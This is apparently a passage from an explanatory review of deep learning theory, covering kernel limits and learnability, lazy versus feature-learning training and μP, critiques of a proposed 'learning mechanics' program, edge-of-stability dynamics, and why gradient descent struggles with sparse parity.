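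If the inputs have length 1 and the response isn't a polynomial, the limiting kernel also guarantees that training can fit any labels. This settles the optimization question in this idealized case. Jacot and colleagues tested the theorem on networks of depth four. At a width of 500, the kernel grew visibly within 200 steps, while at a width of 10,000 it hardly changed.

### Which functions come first, and from how much data

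A fixed kernel makes it possible to solve for the whole course of training. Let *e* be the list of differences between outputs and labels on the training examples. With small steps it obeys d*e*/d*t* = −**K***e*/*n*. The matrix **K**/*n* has *n* perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches a list by some factor λᵢ, the eigenvalue. If *e*ᵢ is the part of the starting error along direction *i*, then

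$$e(t) = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\, e_i .$$

Each part of the error shrinks at its own rate, and no part affects another.

For example, two similar training inputs might each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other. The eigenvectors are then (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.1, so the network learns the average of the two labels nine times as fast as the difference between them. If the labels are 1 and 0, the outputs have risen to about 0.60 and 0.34 by *t* = 3. Their average is already close to the labels' average of 0.5, but their difference is only about 0.26, while the labels differ by 1.

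On 512 digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first direction is almost a constant, so the network gets the average label right quickly. An error along it halves in about 15 units of training time, compared with about 640 along the second. They then gave networks a target that differed from the starting function only along the second direction. In theory, the error should shrink straight along that direction, and wider networks strayed from it less. Directions with small eigenvalues are learned slowly and tend to be noisier, which is a reason to stop training early. This order of learning also fits Arpit and colleagues' observation that networks learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions.

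The eigenvalues also determine how much data each function requires. Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, considers the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the counterpart of eigenvectors when all possible inputs count and not just the training examples. He defines the learnability of a function as a score for how closely the trained network's output aligns with it. For an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, this is approximately

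$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + C},$$

where *C* is the same for all eigenfunctions and falls toward zero as the training set grows. He also proved that the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to exactly *n*, the number of training examples. Together the two results determine *C*. Suppose a kernel has one eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, ten with 0.1 and a thousand with 0.001:

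| Training examples | *C* | Learnability at λ = 1 | at λ = 0.1 | at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.179 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

A hundred examples are enough to learn any combination of the top eleven functions well, but too few to learn much of a target made up of the other thousand.

The sum rule is a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorems. A kernel that makes some functions easier to learn must make others harder, and the total depends only on the number of examples. For these networks, the rule also explains the random-label experiment. The same kernel can fit both true and random labels. But random labels are spread over all the eigenfunctions, most of which have tiny eigenvalues, so fitting them gives the network almost no ability to predict labels for new inputs.

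This comes close to the demanding standard of predicting test error before training. Simon reports that the predictions closely matched the performance of finite networks on four Boolean functions, and that infinite-width results usually become accurate at widths of a few hundred. But the theory covers only the squared loss, and in 2021 researchers knew the eigenfunctions only for the simplest inputs. Simon and colleagues say later work has extended such calculations to realistic data. More importantly, the networks people use are often not in this limit.

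### Lazy and rich training

A network simple enough to solve by hand shows what the infinite-width limit leaves out. It has *N* linear hidden units, a single input fixed at 1, and the output *c*(*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*<sub>*N*</sub>*b*<sub>*N*</sub>), where *a* and *b* are a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and *c* is a fixed scale. Every incoming weight starts at 1, while half the outgoing weights start at 1 and half at −1, so the output starts at zero. Gradient descent with small steps then raises the output to 1.

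| Scale *c* | Hidden units | Change in each weight | Change in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√*N* | 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1/√*N* | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1/*N* | any number | 36% or 55% | 41% |

The theorem uses the scale 1/√*N*. At this scale, ten thousand tiny changes that all push the output the same way are enough to move it, so no single unit has to change much. Jacot and colleagues note that in deep networks too, the wider the layers, the less each hidden unit's response to an input changes, although the changes add up to something significant. With the scale 1/*N*, every unit has to change substantially, however many there are. The units that push the output the right way grow by 55%, and those that push it the wrong way shrink by 36%.

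Feature learning is a change in a network's internal representation of its inputs. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but Simon and colleagues write that all agree it requires at least that the hidden units' responses to a given input change during training. At infinite width with the 1/√*N* scale, these responses don't change, so the network works with the features its random starting weights provide.

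Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is only one way to produce this behavior, which they called lazy training. (The opposite regime, in which features change, later became known as "rich".) For the squared loss, their criterion is that a model trains lazily if

$$\kappa = \|f(\theta_0) - y\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|\nabla f(\theta_0)\|^2}$$

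is much smaller than 1. This is the distance the output has to travel, times its curvature as a function of the weights, divided by its squared slope. In the example above, κ is 0.005 for 10,000 units at the scale 1/√*N*, and 1/2 for any number of units at the scale 1/*N*. If the output starts at zero, multiplying it by a constant α divides κ by α. Almost any smooth model, wide or narrow, therefore becomes lazy once someone multiplies its output by a large enough number. Larger starting weights have the same effect in homogeneous networks, provided the starting output stays bounded.

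To test how lazy training hurts learning, Chizat and colleagues generated labels with a "teacher" network of three hidden units and trained a "student" network of 20 units on 15 labeled examples, with inputs on a circle. When the starting weights were small, the student's units moved and lined up with the teacher's three directions. When the starting weights were large, the units barely moved. Training loss fell to near zero in both cases, but only the student with small starting weights matched the rule behind the labels. In 100 dimensions, with 50 units and 1,000 examples, the test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it leveled off at exactly that of the linearized network. The gap between small and large starting weights remained even when training was stopped at the best moment. Simon and colleagues reproduced the two-dimensional experiment with a student of width 200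 and changed only the factor that multiplies its output. With a factor of 0.1, the units clustered around the teacher's directions, and with a factor of 30, they hardly moved while the loss fell.

### How much the fixed features cost

The 2019 version of the paper by Chizat and colleagues added experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the output of VGG-11, a standard network, by factors from 1 to ten million. As the factor grew, accuracy dropped considerably and then leveled off. They also widened two networks, trained each both ordinarily and lazily, and compared the results with published linear methods that use untrained features.

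| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Linear method, features designed in advance | not given | 82.3% |
| Linear method, random features | not given | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Fixing the features reduces accuracy by less than these figures suggest. The linearized networks got about four in ten *training* images wrong, so much of their error came from poor optimization. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that many eigenvalues were so small that the corresponding errors had hardly begun to shrink. They cite another group's linearized convolutional network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4%. Even so, all the methods with fixed features were less accurate than the ordinary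 networks, and the linearized networks did worse than simpler linear methods.

There is also theoretical evidence in several proofs, listed by Simon and colleagues, that networks can learn with fewer examples than kernel methods when the inputs follow a bell curve and the target depends on only a few directions of the input. The sum rule helps explain why. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions. A fully connected network's limiting kernel treats all directions alike, so all eigenfunctions of the same degree have the same eigenvalue and therefore the same learnability. There are 171,600 independent eigenfunctions of degree three, and total learnability can't exceed the number of examples, so learning any of them to a level of 0.9 takes at least 154,000 examples. That holds even for a cubic function of a single direction, which takes only 100 numbers to specify.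 A network that can first find the direction then only has to learn a function of one variable.

Lazy training may still describe fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning stays close to the linearized regime, which would make sense if the model had already learned the features it needs. But the kernel theory's best results concern the wrong regime for training from scratch. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining feature learning.

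### A limit that keeps feature learning

Features can still change during training when a network is infinitely wide. In 2018 several groups studied networks with one hidden layer at the scale 1/*N*. In this "mean-field" limit, theorists track the distribution of units over the possible weights instead of each unit, much as physicists describe a gas by its density. One of these groups, Chizat and Bach, proved that training reaches the lowest possible loss in this limit if the starting weights are diverse enough. In experiments by Chizat and colleagues with 100-dimensional inputs, widening a student network at the scale 1/√*N* made its test error worse, while at 1/*N* the error stayed close to zero.

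However, the kernel now changes during training, and there is no general counterpart to the learnability formula. Theorists have solved particular cases, in which the first-layer weights grow along the directions that the target depends on and groups of units specialize in different features.

By 2021, other researchers had extended the idea to networks of any depth. Yang and Hu wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example η = η₀ × widthᵏ for the learning rate (the size of each training step), and asked which exponents give sensible training at infinite width. Apart from cases where training has no effect or blows up, the features either stay fixed or change during training. The exponents that let every layer's features change as much as possible became known as the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

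The solvable network shows where such exponents come from. When the scale is 1/*N*, its kernel starts at 2/*N*, so a wider network learns more slowly unless the learning rate grows in proportion to *N*. With η = η₀*N*, the same η₀ gives the same training at every width.

With μP, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which avoids the expense of training the large one many times to find a good value. Under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate for a transformer (the architecture behind language models) falls as the network gets wider, so a value that works for a small model is wrong for a large one. Under μP, the best value barely changes with width. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it describes the limit of infinite width, and practical widths are far smaller than the data sets. Simon and colleagues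 cite early evidence that the few quantities that determine the best learning rate stabilize at modest widths.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues treat results like these as the beginnings of a science they call "learning mechanics". The name is an analogy with physics, because gradients push weights through a space of possible values much as forces move objects. They want quantitative predictions about typical cases rather than guarantees that hold for every source of data.

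They give five lines of evidence, three of which have come up here: solvable models such as the linearized network, infinite limits, and the theory of settings such as the learning rate. Another solvable model is the deep linear network, in which every unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. It learns the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs before the weaker ones.

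A fourth line consists of simple regularities in measurements of whole networks. Scaling laws are the best known. Others are neural collapse and the behavior of sharpness under gradient descent. In neural collapse, which occurs late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same response to all examples of a class, and the average responses of the different classes are equally far from one another. Theorists have since explained this arrangement as the one that minimizes a standard loss when training includes a little weight decay.

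The last line of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and as language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. This would help theorists, because behavior that many systems share should depend on few of their details. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because whether two representations count as similar depends heavily on the method used to compare them.

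Much of the program depends on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which is that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If so, a larger network would do better because it approximates the infinite one more closely, and a smaller network's only advantage would be that it needs less data, time, memory and computing. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

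This condition is hard to meet. Finite networks often beat their lazy limits, but that doesn't qualify, because the feature-learning limit provides the same benefit. A defender can answer any future counterexample the same way, by looking for a better limit. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise, let alone proved it. They also point out that the order of limits can matter. A network with infinitely many weights and a fixed data set fits that data perfectly and can't show how loss depends on model size, so a theory of scaling laws probably has to let the network and the data set grow together.

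Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a theory of natural data, the right measure of simplicity, a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs, and an agreed definition of a feature. No one knows why Adam and similar methods train language models better than plain gradient descent does, either. They expect a theory to resolve such questions within about a decade, and suggest that partial theories of single components will be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

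### Critics and a partial change of mind

*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 essay on an AI safety research forum, describes the paper as more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment. The reviewer finds the case that *some* theory will emerge more convincing than the case that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that researchers have so far mostly used learning mechanics to explain what experimenters already knew. Rules for scaling the learning rate are an exception, but engineers could also find them by experiment or from toy models.

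The criticism about toy models seems fair, given the three lines of algebra above. It is less fair to say that such theories only explain known facts, because the kernel theory predicted test errors in advance, though only for simple tasks and the squared loss.

The reviewer also objects that the program is not ambitious enough. Its goal is to predict averages such as the loss, not to find out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could succeed completely and still be of little help to someone auditing that network. In a related discussion, the reviewer went further, arguing that the classical approach had failed and that academics had responded by lowering their ambitions until the work was no longer interesting. In the reviewer's view, anyone proposing a new approach should be able to say what insight the old one lacked.

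One reply compared the field to physics before the standard model of particles, when each tool explained only a fraction of what people observed and critics could have dismissed all the tools. The reviewer answered that physicists in the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of and had good reason to think they knew its source of energy. Researchers have found regularities in deep learning, such as scaling laws, but have only rudimentary ideas about how training produces capable networks.

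A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued instead that if sophisticated theories of training still can't explain language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. People can see that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory can yet derive this from the loss functions for the three tasks. The reviewer replied that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that the data matter, and that generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any data. Simon and colleagues had anticipated the commenter's argument and think the field needs theories of both training and data. The learnability formula supports this view, because the architecture and the input distribution together determine the eigenvalues, and the labels determine which eigenfunctions the network must learn.

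Within days the reviewer had become somewhat more positive. The reviewer had thought of μP as the isolated achievement of one brilliant researcher, but further reading showed that it grew out of years of work on mean-field limits and on how signals pass through wide random networks, and that the predictions of this work had held up in practice. The reviewer still considered it far from established that theory would explain why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns, and saw nothing in the mean-field work that resolved the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter. When a reader objected that μP merely keeps the signals in a network at a stable size and seemed unlikely to help with safety, the reviewer agreed that its main use probably lies elsewhere.

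## Why gradient descent does not diverge: the edge of stability

Gradient descent could fail to fit the training examples by getting stuck at weights where the loss is still high, or by diverging, with steps so long that each one lands farther from a solution than the last. For very wide networks, theorists have proved that neither happens if the steps are short enough. Ordinary training uses much longer steps and should diverge according to the textbook condition for stability. Researchers now know in some detail why it doesn't.

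### What extra width guarantees

In the kernel limit, training can fit any labels. In 2019, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song proved that gradient descent with small enough steps can also bring the training loss of a finite-width network arbitrarily close to zero. They assumed random starting weights, no two training inputs too close together, and more units per layer than a high power of the number of examples. As in lazy training, each weight barely has to change, and training cannot get stuck near the starting weights.

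Overparameterization can therefore make optimization easy. But the theorem assumes networks far wider than real ones, which often don't train lazily. In the proof, the loss also falls at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the loss doesn't fall at every step when step sizes are practical.

### The textbook condition

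Take a loss with one weight, ½λ*x*², where λ is the curvature and the best weight is zero. The gradient is λ*x*, so with a step size of 0.1 each step gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,\lambda x_t = (1-0.1\lambda)\,x_t.$$

If the curvature is 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9. The weight overshoots zero every time but ends up closer, and after 50 steps only 0.5% of the original error remains. If the curvature is 21, each step multiplies the weight by −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times its original size. The weight diverges when the curvature exceeds 20, or in general 2/η for step size η.

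A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) describes this curvature near any given weights, and its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η. The textbook advice is therefore to keep η below 2 divided by the sharpness. If the sharpness stays below 2/η everywhere, every step lowers the loss.

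### The sharpness rises to the threshold

To keep random batches from obscuring the pattern, Cohen and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples. In their main example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. With a step size of 2/600 and the squared loss, the sharpness rose almost continually but stayed below the threshold of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

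With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, farther each time, as they would on a quadratic. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. The loss soon began falling again, with many brief rises, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. Meanwhile, the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

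Another experiment shows that the step size was limiting the sharpness. When the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and leveled off only at the new threshold.

They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures with two losses, and in a transformer trained on text. Avoiding the edge of stability is possible but very slow. When they trained a VGG network with practically infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Stable training would need a step size below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, which puts the sharpness threshold at 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

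### How the swings correct themselves

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the swings stop growing. The following loss with two weights shows the mechanism:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12(20+y)\,x^2 - \tfrac12 y$$

This is a valley. The weight *x* is the position across it and *y* the position along it. The floor, at *x* = 0, slopes downward as *y* increases, but the walls get steeper, because the curvature across the valley is 20 + *y*. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives

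$$x \leftarrow -(1+0.1y)\,x, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.05\,(1-x^2).$$

Starting near the floor with *y* = 0, training goes through four stages.

1. **Sharpening.** While *x* is tiny, each step raises *y*, and with it the sharpness, by about 0.05. The sharpness passes the threshold of 20.
2. **Blowup.** At a sharpness of 21, each step multiplies *x* by −1.1. The weights bounce between the valley walls in growing swings, and the loss goes up.
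3. **Self-stabilization.** Once *x* is larger than 1 in either direction, 1 − *x*² is negative and *y* starts to fall. At a distance of 3 from the floor, each step lowers the sharpness by 0.4, eight times as fast as it rose.
4. **Return to stability.** At a sharpness of 19, each step multiplies *x* by −0.9. The swings die down and the sharpness begins to rise again.

From a point high on a valley wall, the loss decreases toward parts of the valley where the walls are gentler. Each gradient step therefore moves partly in that direction, whichever wall it starts from. This movement adds up over many steps, while the movement across the valley alternates in direction and cancels.

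The same thing happens in any smooth loss. Let $\bar w$ be a point on the valley floor, *u* the steepest direction, *S* the sharpness and *x* the distance from the floor along *u*. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

The textbook analysis stops at the second term, which produces the bouncing. The third term, which comes from the loss's third derivatives, makes each gradient descent step on the loss also a gradient descent step on the sharpness. The size of the sharpness step grows with the square of the swing.

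In the example, training can't make lasting progress, because the only way to keep lowering the loss is to move where the sharpness is higher. A real network can reduce the loss in many other directions. Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to a path made of ordinary steps without the part that would push the sharpness above 2/η. The loss falls steadily along this path. The theorem covers a limited number of steps and assumes that only one direction is unstable, that the higher derivatives are well behaved, and that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising. In experiments with a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a small transformer, all trained on the squared loss, gradient descent stayed close to the predicted path throughout training. With the logistic loss, some of the assumptions failed and the equations needed a more general form.

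### Predicting the average path

Several directions usually become unstable during training, and their swings then interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the problem by predicting only the average path. Averaged over the swings, *x* is zero but *x*² is not. If σ² is the average of *x*², the averaged weights follow

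$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value makes the downward push from the swings cancel the upward push from training:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{-2\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

In the valley example this gives σ² = 1, and at *x* = ±1 the sharpness indeed stops changing. The full method handles any number of unstable directions. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting curve a central flow.

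The central flow was tested on six kinds of small network, including convolutional networks and transformers, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and a sorting task. In one vision transformer, the sharpness reached the threshold around step 2,900, and the curvature in a second direction reached it around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while the path with infinitesimal steps drifted far away. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings in each unstable direction and the average training loss. The loss along the flow never rises, so the spikes in the measured loss come from oscillation in the unstable directions rather than from lost progress.

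This is a strong test, because the theory predicts where the weights of a real network go and not just how quickly the loss falls. But the derivation is informal, and the prediction takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could check it only on small networks. The prediction is less accurate for large steps, for the cross-entropy loss (the −ln *p* loss that most classifiers use), and for ReLUs, which are units that switch sharply at zero. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another continuous model, which reproduces not only the average path but also the spikes and the swings in sharpness.

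### Why the sharpness rises

Self-stabilization explains why sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises in the first place. Networks whose output is a product of weights offer a partial answer. Suppose all weights start at 0.1, the label is 10, and training lowers half the squared error. With two weights, the sharpness rises from about 10 at the start to 20 at the solution. With three weights, it rises from about 1 to 65. Changing one weight changes the output in proportion to the product of the others, so the output becomes more sensitive to each weight as the weights grow.

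Simon and colleagues note that theorists have proved progressive sharpening for deep linear networks, but that no one has yet explained it quantitatively for realistic networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves progressive sharpening for a very small nonlinear classifier with particular step sizes and starting weights. The sharpness of this classifier rises because training moves some examples' scores closer to zero, where the logistic loss curves most.

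Experiments suggest some of what a general explanation must cover. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that the sharpness rises more in deeper networks and with more training data. The evidence on the effect of width is conflicting. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), which used large batches, reports that the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize.

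### Random batches and adaptive steps

In stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness of the full loss usually stays below 2/η, and it is lower when the batches of examples are smaller. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, batch sharpness, settles at 2/η. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged with more weight on batches with larger gradients.

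Suppose there is one weight and two examples, with losses 5*x*² and 15*x*², and each batch contains one example. The curvatures are 10 and 30, so the full loss has a curvature of 20. Batch sharpness weights each curvature by the squared gradient. The steeper loss has a gradient three times as large, so its curvature counts nine times as much, and the batch sharpness is (10 + 9 × 30)/10 = 28. On average, a step lowers the loss of its own batch only if 28 is below 2/η, which is stricter than the full-loss condition that 20 be below 2/η.

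Random batches make the weights jitter at any curvature, so jitter alone doesn't prove that training is at the edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano tested for the edge by suddenly increasing the step size or shrinking the batches. The loss shot up only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Before that, the jitter grew a little and settled.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) extends self-stabilization to explain the lower sharpness. Noise keeps the weights bouncing even when the walls are gentle enough that the swings would otherwise die out, and the bouncing pushes the sharpness down. In the valley example, gradient noise across the valley with a variance of 10 would lower the balance point from 20 to 19.5. Like the original theory, this one allows only one unstable direction.

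Cohen, Damian and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, an adaptive method that is Adam without momentum (carrying over part of each previous step). When they switched off the sharpness penalty in this flow, training moved into steeper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly, so the swings helped RMSProp train faster. But central flows don't yet cover momentum or random batches, and most large networks train with both. Even with full batches, *The Road Taken* (2026) finds that several optimizers settle at levels that differ systematically from the standard thresholds, and proposes a correction that removes most of the difference.

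### Do flatter solutions generalize better?

If large steps keep gradient descent out of sharp regions, they might also partly explain why the networks it trains do well on new examples. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalize better because their weights can be described in fewer bits, which is also the idea behind PAC-Bayes bounds.

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness alone can't determine test error. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it can greatly change the sharpness. For example, suppose a model's output is the product of two weights and the label is 10. The solutions (√10, √10), (10, 1) and (100, 0.1) all compute the same function, but their sharpness is 20,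 101 and about 10,000. A PAC-Bayes bound stays valid after such a rescaling, but it may become much looser.

Despite this objection, sharpness may still be informative about how well the solutions that training finds generalize. Damian and colleagues cite several studies in which lower sharpness accompanied better generalization, and in their own experiment full-batch gradient descent generalized better with larger steps. Methods designed to seek flat minima have also performed well on various tasks. But changing the step size changes the whole path of training, so such a correlation doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement. With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness also tends to fall late in training because the classifier becomes more confident in predictions that are already correct.

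In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks using measures of sharpness that don't change under rescaling and found no reliable correlation between sharpness and generalization. Sharpness correlated with training settings such as the step size, and those settings helped generalization in some cases and hurt it in others. On inputs from a different source than the training data, sharper networks sometimes did better.

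## Parity and hierarchical data: which functions gradient descent can learn

Training can also fail without diverging. Gradient descent gets information about the target function from gradients, so it struggles to learn functions that barely affect the gradients, including some very simple ones.

### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity problem, each input has *n* bits, but only *k* of them affect the label. The label indicates whether an odd number of those *k* bits are on, and the learner is not given their positions. With *k* = 2, this is XOR with irrelevant bits added.

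A small network can compute the answer. For *k* = 3, let *s* be the number of relevant bits that are on. The sum

$$\max(0,s) - 2\max(0,s-1) + 2\max(0,s-2)$$

is 0, 1, 0 and 1 as *s* goes from 0 to 3, so three hidden units are enough. With 50 input bits, such a network has 157 weights.

Solving the problem also takes few examples. There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50. A wrong choice gives the right label on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is below 0.1%. A program that tries all 19,600 choices would finish almost instantly.

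Parity is hard for gradient descent because a partly correct guess does no better than a completely wrong one. If we code "on" as −1 and "off" as 1, the label is the product of the relevant bits. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, and the guess is 1, 2 and 4. The product of the two parities is *x*₃*x*₄, because *x*₁² and *x*₂² are always 1. On random inputs *x*₃*x*₄ averages zero, so the two parities are uncorrelated. The same is true of any two parities on different sets of bits.

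Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that this leaves the gradient with almost no information about which bits matter. For the squared loss, the target affects the gradient for a single weight only through the average of *y* · *g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) is the rate at which the output for *x* changes with that weight. Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squared correlations of *g* with all 19,600 of them add up to at most the average of *g*², just as the squared components of a vector along perpendicular axes add up to at most its squared length. The typical correlation is therefore at most 1/√19,600, or 1/140, of the typical size of *g*.

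Over all the weights together, the theorem says that

$$\text{variance of the gradient across targets} \;\le\; \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate targets and *G*² limits the average squared length of the output's gradient. The theorem holds for any architecture at any fixed weights, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem. If any subset of *d* bits might matter, there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> candidates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10*d* units on such parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

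If the gradient hardly changes even when the target varies widely, training will probably give the same result whatever the target is. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) states this general principle and extends the analysis to families of functions that are only approximately independent of one another.

### The statistical-query limit

Michael Kearns's statistical-query model can be used to prove how much work a learning problem such as parity takes. A learner in this model chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average over the data source, accurate to within a tolerance τ. The learner never sees individual examples. A gradient computed from a very large batch with limited precision is a list of such averages.

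The argument about perpendicular axes applies here too. A query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities, and the learner may receive the same answer for all the others. At a tolerance of 0.1, a query rules out at most 100 candidates, so finding three bits out of 50 can take at least 196 queries, and finding three out of 1,000 can take about 1.7 million. In general, the number of queries grows like *n*<sup>*k*</sup>, while the number of examples needed to determine the answer grows only like *k* ln *n*.

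This limit doesn't cover learners that use individual examples. If all labels are correct, each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the hidden set, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A few more than *n* examples are usually enough to find the set by Gaussian elimination. This method fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that the running time must then grow like *n* to a power proportional to *k*, and some cryptographic schemes rely on that assumption.

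Stochastic gradient descent uses individual examples, at least in small batches, so an uninformative average gradient doesn't prove that it can't learn parity, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) works out when the limit applies. Suppose training rounds gradients to multiples of ρ and uses *b* examples per step. If *b* is much larger than ln(*n*)/ρ², stochastic gradient descent can learn no more than a statistical-query learner. If *b* is below 1/(8ρ), which is 125 examples when ρ = 0.001, it can imitate any method that learns from examples. However, the imitation requires a network specially built so that its weight updates carry out the steps of another algorithm, and engineers don't build networks that way.

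The limit also depends on the inputs being uniformly random. If each bit is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, the product of a three-bit parity and a single bit averages 1/4 for a relevant bit and 1/16 for an irrelevant one. Simple averages then reveal the relevant bits.

### Ordinary networks learn sparse parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested ordinary networks on sparse parities with up to 30 uniformly random input bits, of which two to four were relevant, and fresh examples at every step. The experiments covered 15 architectures, mostly small multilayer perceptrons, with three losses, three kinds of random starting weights and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least one of four step sizes led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs.

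The number of steps grew roughly like *n* to a power proportional to *k*, consistent with the statistical-query limit, though the power increased on larger problems. The networks had no built-in preference for functions of a few bits. In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly dropped to zero.

Training does not appear to search at random during the long plateau. A random search would sometimes find the answer right away, but in a million runs, none succeeded much earlier than usual. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times even when they used different examples.

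Barak and colleagues instead found steady progress that doesn't show in the loss. Consider a single hidden unit whose weights all start at 1, and measure progress by the average product of its output and the label. The gradient for weight *i* is then the average of *y* · *x*ᵢ over all inputs, counting as zero those that don't make the unit's sum positive. If bit *i* is relevant, multiplying by *x*ᵢ removes it from the product of relevant bits and leaves a parity of *k* − 1 bits. If bit *i* is irrelevant, multiplying adds it to the product and gives a parity of *k* + 1 bits. Whether the sum is positive depends on which value most of the bits have, and this majority correlates more strongly with the smaller parity.

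With 51 bits, four of them relevant, the gradient has a size of about 0.00115 for each relevant weight, about 16 times the 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. But a batch needs about 380,000 examples before the random error in the gradient is as small as even the larger of these values. With smaller batches, training can add up many noisy updates over many steps.

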